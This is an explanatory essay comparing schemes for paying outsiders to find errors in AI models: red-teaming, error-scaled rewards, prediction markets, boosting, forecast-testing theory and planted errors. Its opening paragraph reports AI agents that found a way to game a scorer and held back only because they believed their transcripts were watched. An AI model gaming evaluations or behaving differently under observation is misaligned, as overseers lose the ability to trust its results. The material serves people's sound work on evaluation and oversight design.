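Hiding how the resolver works is a weaker defence. The FAR.AI paper advises against relying on secrecy, since researchers have often fooled systems they couldn't inspect. In the OpenAI incident, the agents found a general way to produce winning answers within hours, and could have received a perfect score by submitting them. They didn't because they wrongly believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and disqualify them. Their uncertainty delayed the cheating but also gave them a reason to attack another company for information.

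It is safer to publish the resolver's rules and hide only which messages it will check, by picking them at random after betting closes.

Outside funding removes a developer's financial reason to prefer weak bettors, but the developer can still control what bettors see. Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI set the dates their investigation covered, supplied the data and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators agreed on the questions with OpenAI in advance, and their report includes a statement on whether the redactions left out anything important.

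Outside funding also makes planting flaws more tempting. If a developer funds its own scheme, the company pays whatever a dishonest employee wins. If someone else funds it, the company itself could plant a flaw and share the winnings. As a compromise, the developer could pay the rewards while an independent body chooses the bettors, sets the rules and checks the claims. The developer would still save money when bettors found little, but it would have less power to make that happen, and planting a flaw would cost it money.

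## Choosing a scheme and knowing when to stop

A sponsor that has decided who pays the bettors and who judges their claims still has to choose a scheme. The table compares the four schemes, using the fraud model for most of the dollar figures.

| | Red-teaming | Rewards scaled to the error | Prediction market | Boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors it suits | Rare, severe failures that someone can provoke | Confident mistakes that a person can recognise | Wrong probabilities, when different people know different things | Patterns in data the sponsor already has |
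| What settlement needs | A judge for each attempt | The right answer for each submission | An outcome that nobody knows until trading closes | Many labelled cases and a holdout set |
| What a find costs | A few dollars in a large contest, thousands for a hard target | 45 cents for each missed fraud scored at 10% | $15.37 on average per corrected message with b = $100 | Computing time, or $20 if an outsider supplies the Portuguese correction |
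| Cost when there is nothing to find | The whole fee | $225 for 5,000 blind submissions, or nothing on average with an entry fee | Nothing on average, apart from settlement | Labels and computing time |
| Main weakness | Doesn't show how often the failures happen | Pays for noise | Can reward traders for waiting | Can't use outside information |

No published experiment appears to have run all four schemes on the same model with the same budget. The closest experiments compare one scheme with a simpler alternative. For example, Attenberg and colleagues compared paid players with sampling, and Todasco compared predictions with and without stakes. Neither result shows whether a sponsor would find more errors by spending $10,000 on prizes or on a market subsidy. A direct test would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could plant the same 20 faults in four copies of a model, give each scheme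 the same money and similar bettors, and count the faults found under each. Until someone does this, the choice depends mostly on the kind of error and on how soon the right answer arrives.

### Three cases

For the fraud model, boosting should come first because complaints from victims' banks already supply labels. If the data include language and account age, a program can find the Portuguese fault with some computing time. The sponsor can then pay outsiders for certificates against the repaired model, which avoids paying for corrections that the program would have found. A market on each message would be a poor choice because the company has only seconds to decide whether to deliver it. Scammers change their methods, so the sponsor needs something that keeps running after the main search, such as an automated bettor whose wealth it tracks on live traffic.

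A chatbot that must never give working instructions for a nerve agent calls for red-teaming, with a large prize for the first person to find each way past the safeguards. If the chatbot fails on one ordinary prompt in ten million, a tester needs about 30 million ordinary prompts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Maillart and colleagues cite a similar rule from software testing, that reaching a failure rate of one in a billion takes a billion tests. Boosting would therefore have almost no failures to learn from. A market could estimate the failure rate, but the sponsor wants to find and remove the failures. The sponsor should probably also pay some specialists a salary, since they may go months without finding anything.

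Markets are harder to use on a model that forecasts distant events, because the bets take years to settle. If the model gives an event in 2035 a 10% chance, a bettor who buys a 10-cent ticket has to wait nine years for a possible dollar. She could instead invest the 10 cents at 5% interest and have about 15.5 cents by then, so she has no reason to buy even if she thinks the chance is 15%. The sponsor can start by looking for contradictions among the model's forecasts, which it can check immediately, and then run a market on related questions that settle within a year. Boosting can use the same short-term questions to correct a general fault, such as leaning too far towards 50%. But the sponsor then has to assume that the model makes the same kind of error about 2035 as about next year, which it can't check in time.

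### When nobody profits

Suppose 300 people bet against the repaired fraud model for three months and none of them makes money. The model may have no exploitable error left, or the bettors may have lacked the skill to find a complicated pattern or the payment records that would have revealed one. They may also have had too little capital. In a market with b = $100, someone with $26 can correct one Portuguese message, then has to wait for the outcome before correcting another. Or the search may not have been worth their time. At $10,000 per unit of squared error, a fault like the Portuguese one earns $20, which is too little for two days' work.

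Failed bets are better evidence than an absence of bets. If someone buys 10-cent tickets on 500 messages from a group and 50 are fraudulent, the group's true fraud rate is probably no higher than 13%. But if nobody bets on messages in Finnish for three months, that provides no evidence about their fraud rate.

Even if many bets against a forecaster fail, it may have no predictive skill. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) describes a forecaster that starts at 0% and then repeats the last outcome, giving the next message a 100% chance of fraud if the last one was fraudulent and 0% otherwise. Someone who buys one ticket on every message can never be more than $1 ahead, because each fraud raises the price of the next ticket to $1. Yet if 10% of messages are fraudulent at random, this forecaster gets about 18% of them wrong, and its squared error is twice that of a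 forecaster who always says 10%.

A bettor who looks at the scores can easily beat it by taking the free tickets. But mathematicians have proved that more sophisticated forecasters, though still ignorant, can pass a very broad class of tests.

### Passing tests without knowledge

One of these is Foster and Vohra's 1998 algorithm, whose forecasts are calibrated whatever the outcomes are. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) gives a short proof that treats forecasting as a game against Nature, which chooses the outcomes.

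1. The forecaster may give only round numbers, such as 0%, 10%, 20% and so on.
2. Suppose Nature has to announce its strategy first, including any random choices it will make but not how they will turn out. The forecaster can then work out the chance of rain each day and round it, so its forecasts will be close to calibrated.
3. By von Neumann's theorem on two-player games, the forecaster can do equally well without the announcement, as long as it may choose its forecasts at random.

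The randomness is essential. If Nature could see each forecast, it could send rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and sunshine otherwise, and no forecaster could be calibrated.

Alvaro Sandroni extended the result in 2003 to any test that meets two conditions. The test has to give a result after a fixed number of outcomes, and it has to have a high probability, such as 95%, of passing a forecaster who gives the true probabilities. For every such test, some ignorant forecaster passes with at least that probability, whatever the outcomes. The argument again lets Nature go first. If Nature announces how it will choose the outcomes, the forecaster can give the true probabilities as its forecasts, so the test has to pass it with that probability.

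The 20-unit rule for judging a lone bettor meets both conditions if the sponsor sets a deadline. So for any fixed betting strategy, some forecaster who knows nothing about fraud can hold the bettor below 20 units with at least 95% probability. Keeping the strategy secret doesn't help, because, as Foster and Vohra point out, choosing secretly among several tests amounts to one larger test, which the theorem also covers.

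Even a tester who collects data forever can fail to expose the ignorant forecaster. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) drops the deadline and proves almost the same result for tests that use only the outcomes and the forecasts actually made.

These results are less alarming for a model that doesn't change, because the ignorant strategies work by responding to past outcomes. A fraud model with fixed weights that receives only the text of each message gets no information about which earlier messages were fraudulent, so it can't use these strategies. A model that the company retrains every night could use them, at least in principle, and so could a small program that adjusts the model's scores after each complaint. A sponsor should therefore freeze the whole system, including any such program, while people bet against it.

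### Building a forecaster that one bettor can't beat

Sandroni's theorem proves that an ignorant forecaster exists for each test but doesn't provide a practical way to build one. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2005), in *Defensive Forecasting*, give a simple method. Before each forecast, the bettor announces a rule S(p), the number of tickets she will buy at each price p, with negative numbers for sales. The rule must be continuous, so a tiny change in price can't cause a sudden jump in her order. The forecaster then chooses a price as follows:

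- If S(p) is zero at some price, choose that price. She doesn't bet, so she can't gain.
- If S(p) is positive at every price, choose 100%. She pays a dollar for tickets worth at most a dollar.
- If S(p) is negative at every price, choose 0%. She sells tickets for nothing and may have to pay out on them.

These are the only possibilities, because a continuous rule can't go from positive to negative without passing through zero. Her wealth therefore never rises.

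Suppose the forecaster has priced two messages so far. The one at 20% was fraud, so its ticket was 80 cents too cheap, and the one at 60% was legitimate, so its ticket was 60 cents too expensive. The bettor expects similar prices to be wrong in similar ways, and gives each past error more weight if its price is closer to the new one:

S(p) = 0.8 × (1 − |p − 0.2|) − 0.6 × (1 − |p − 0.6|)

At a price of 20% she would buy 0.44 tickets, and at 60% she would sell 0.12. In between, S(p) = 0.72 − 1.4p, which is zero at about 51.4%. The forecaster announces 51.4% without reading any of the messages, and she doesn't trade, so she makes no profit.

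A computer can find this price by repeatedly testing the midpoint of the range and keeping the half that contains the zero. Ten rounds narrow the range to about a tenth of a percentage point. Vovk and colleagues tested a forecaster of this type on 1,000 simulated coin tosses, and its forecasts were almost identical to those of a standard rule based on the share of heads so far. When they then fed it 1,000 zeros, its forecasts fell fairly quickly.

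As in logical induction, the method can fail against a bettor who switches abruptly from buying to selling at 50%, but a forecaster can handle such a bettor by randomising slightly around 50%.

A defensive forecaster is only as good as the bettor it defends against. If the bettor's rule ignores language, the forecaster's scores can be wrong for every Portuguese message. If her rule uses language and account age, the forecaster has to correct its errors on new Portuguese accounts to keep her from winning. More generally, Perdomo and Recht prove that when bettors base their stakes on a fixed list of features of the message and its price, their average gain per message shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T, where T is the number of messages. The method can therefore produce useful forecasts, but all the knowledge in them comes from the bettor's choice of features and from past outcomes.

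### Ways to expose an ignorant forecaster

One remedy is to compare two forecasters. *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) looks at the periods in which one expert says 40% and another says 30%. The event can't happen both 40% and 30% of the time, so if they disagree like this often enough, at least one of them fails. A true expert always passes in the long run. An ignorant one competing with a true expert fails for all but a small set of possible true probabilities. "Small" has a technical meaning here that doesn't guarantee the real world is unlikely to belong to that set.

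Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, explain why a second expert makes such a difference. Sandroni's proof works because a random choice among several sets of true probabilities is itself a set of probabilities, which the ignorant forecaster can adopt. A rival who knows which set is the true one can forecast better. Their test identifies the informed expert within a fixed time, unless the two experts' forecasts are close.

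In both tests, the experts must forecast without seeing each other's current forecasts. A sponsor should likewise collect the target model's scores before showing it any bets, because Vovk and colleagues' forecaster wins by seeing the bettor's rule first.

Comparing forecasters doesn't prove that the winner is right. In *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts*, Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2019) imagine that a fair coin decides whether it rains, while one forecaster always gives a 60% chance of rain and another always gives 10%. After five wet days and five dry ones, the first forecaster's probability for that record is about 135 times the second's. Someone who used the first forecaster's probabilities to bet against the second's would have turned one unit into about 135, even though both forecasters are wrong. Similarly, a bettor who wins against the fraud model has shown that her scores are better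 than the model's, but the next bettor's may be better still.

Another remedy limits the forecaster's computing power. *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2006) describes a test in which some sequences of outcomes encode a large number followed by its prime factors. When such a sequence appears, a forecaster fails if, after seeing the number, it gave the factors a probability below some small ε. A forecaster with the true probabilities rarely fails, because events with a probability below ε rarely happen. To pass on every sequence, an ignorant forecaster would have to give the right factors a probability of at least ε for every number. Anyone could then factor the number by sampling from its forecasts about 1/ε times, but factoring has no known efficient solution on ordinary computers. The tester only has to multiply the factors and check that they are prime.

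No sponsor would use this test, because fraudulent messages don't contain factoring problems. But the test does show that the ignorant forecaster in Sandroni's theorem may need an impossible amount of computing power. This does little to protect simple tests, since the defensive forecaster above needs only a few steps of arithmetic.

A tester can also demand the forecaster's complete theory in advance, including what it would predict after events that never happen. For some tests of complete theories, an ignorant forecaster has no guaranteed way to pass. A frozen AI model suits these tests unusually well because the sponsor can run it on any input. But Fortnow and Vohra describe the known tests as computationally infeasible, and *A nonmanipulable test* (2009) doesn't claim that its test is likely to reject an ignorant forecaster.

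*Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) finds that sponsors can sometimes avoid testing by offering a contract that only real experts would accept. This can work when experts can gather more information and charlatans can't, but a charlatan with certain beliefs will still accept any contract that experts accept.

### Signs that the search is nearly over

A sponsor can never be sure that no errors remain, but it can estimate whether looking for more is worth the cost. It can raise Schechter's bounty until it equals the loss from the smallest fault worth repairing. If capable people are still searching and nobody claims the bounty, finding another error would probably cost more than it would save. But reports can also fall off because hunters have moved to newer programmes, as happened in the HackerOne data.

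Repeated reports of the same fault help to tell these explanations apart. Suppose bettors submit 200 valid reports, and ten faults appear in only one report each. A method developed by Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good puts the chance that the next valid report describes a new fault at about 10/200, or 5%. If 100 faults had appeared only once, the chance would be about 50%, and the sponsor should keep going.

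The method assumes that bettors search independently and report whatever they find. If only the first finder is paid, people may not report a fault they think someone else has already reported. A small payment for duplicates would give the sponsor better information, but it would also attract people who copy reports. Ten copies of one AI system could produce many duplicates because they all look in the same places.

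### Planted errors

A more direct check is to plant errors and count how many the bettors find. *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske, 2024) proposes planting bugs mainly to attract searchers, who might otherwise not look because a real bug may not exist. A planted bug is certain to exist, and the sponsor can make it easy to find.

In one of the paper's examples, scaled to dollars, a company has a $500 budget and invites two people to search for a bug. There is a 50% chance that a real bug exists, and finding it would be worth $2,000 to the company. Each person who searches has a 50% chance of finding it, and searching costs each of them between nothing and $1,000. If the whole budget is a prize for the real bug, each person has a 12% chance of searching. If the company moves about a third of the budget to a prize for a planted bug, that chance rises to 22%, and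 the company's expected benefit after paying prizes rises from $88 to $111.

In Gersbach and colleagues' mathematical model, one planted bug is enough to get this benefit, because any prize money for planted bugs should go to the planted bug that is easiest to find. The company in the example doesn't need a planted bug if its budget is above about $941, since the prize for the real bug can then attract enough searching by itself. Gersbach and colleagues don't test these results on real bug hunters.

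The sponsor has to prove that it planted the error beforehand. Otherwise it could promise an easy prize that doesn't exist, or pay less for an embarrassing real error by calling it a planted one. Gersbach and colleagues suggest publishing a cryptographic commitment, which hides the error until the sponsor reveals it and can't be altered in the meantime. A notary could do the same job. Planted errors also help to decide which reports to check first. The researchers cite a study in which fewer than 25% of submissions to major bounty platforms were valid, and suggest starting with reports from people who have also found a planted error.

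To estimate how many errors remain, a sponsor needs to plant more than one error of its own. Suppose it plants 20 in a test copy of the fraud model, and bettors find 16 of them (80%) along with 40 real errors. If they also found 80% of the real errors, there are 40/0.8 = 50 real errors, and about ten remain.

With only 20 planted errors, this estimate is rough. Bettors who find 16 of 20 could plausibly have a true success rate from 56% to 94%, which would put the total number of real errors between about 42 and 71. Planting more errors narrows the range, but it doesn't help if planted errors are easier to find than real ones. If bettors find real errors at half the rate, 40%, there are 100 real errors and 60 are still unfound. Developers are likely to plant the kinds of error they can imagine, and bettors may look for those first. An error that nobody can see without payment records will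 be missing from both counts.

The estimate can also be too high if the planted errors are unusually obscure, because bettors will find a smaller share of them than of the real ones. Counting one Portuguese fault as seven because seven people described it differently has the same effect. Even an accurate total doesn't measure the harm, since the ten remaining errors could affect a handful of messages or a tenth of the traffic. The sponsor should plant errors of different sizes and kinds, and make a separate estimate for each kind if there are enough errors of that kind.

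### Paying people to keep watching

Schemes that cost nothing when there is nothing to find also give nobody a reason to stay ready for the next error. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) examines this problem in a proposal for private regulators of AI companies. Under the proposal, governments set safety targets, and each company must hire a licensed private regulator to check that it meets them.

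In their model, a good regulator spends 1 unit on tools and staff, and catches an unsafe company 60% of the time. A poor regulator spends nothing extra and catches none. The government can pay regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch. It can instead use what Bova and colleagues call vigilant incentives, which pay every regulator but take the money back from any that misses an unsafe company. The table gives each regulator's profit when the payment is 1.2 units.

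| What companies do | Bounty: good regulator | Bounty: poor regulator | Vigilant: good regulator | Vigilant: poor regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always act safely | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Never act safely | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Act safely only under a good regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row describes companies that watch how carefully their regulator works and behave accordingly. A good regulator deters them, so it catches nobody and never earns a bounty. Regulators therefore learn to save money by doing poor work, and the companies go back to being unsafe. Bova and colleagues warn that such regulators "will only give us a false impression of safety". The bounty in the table is too small to cover the cost of good work even when every company is unsafe, but a larger one wouldn't solve the problem, because against these companies a good regulator loses 1 unit however large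 the bounty is.

Vigilant incentives make good work profitable for regulators facing the same companies. But if companies behave safely for long enough, a poor regulator earns 1.2 units and a good one only 0.2, so standards can slip again. The government also has to discover failures that the regulators missed, which may be hard if it hired them for their expertise. The conclusion also depends on companies being able to see how good their regulator is before deciding how to behave.

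A sponsor of bets faces a similar choice with red-teamers and automated auditors. If it pays only for errors, its best searchers may leave once the developer has fixed most of the errors, just before a new version of the model introduces more. The sponsor could instead pay a few searchers a regular fee and withhold part of it when they miss an error they should have found. It could plant errors to check their work without waiting for a real failure, provided the searchers can't tell which errors it planted.
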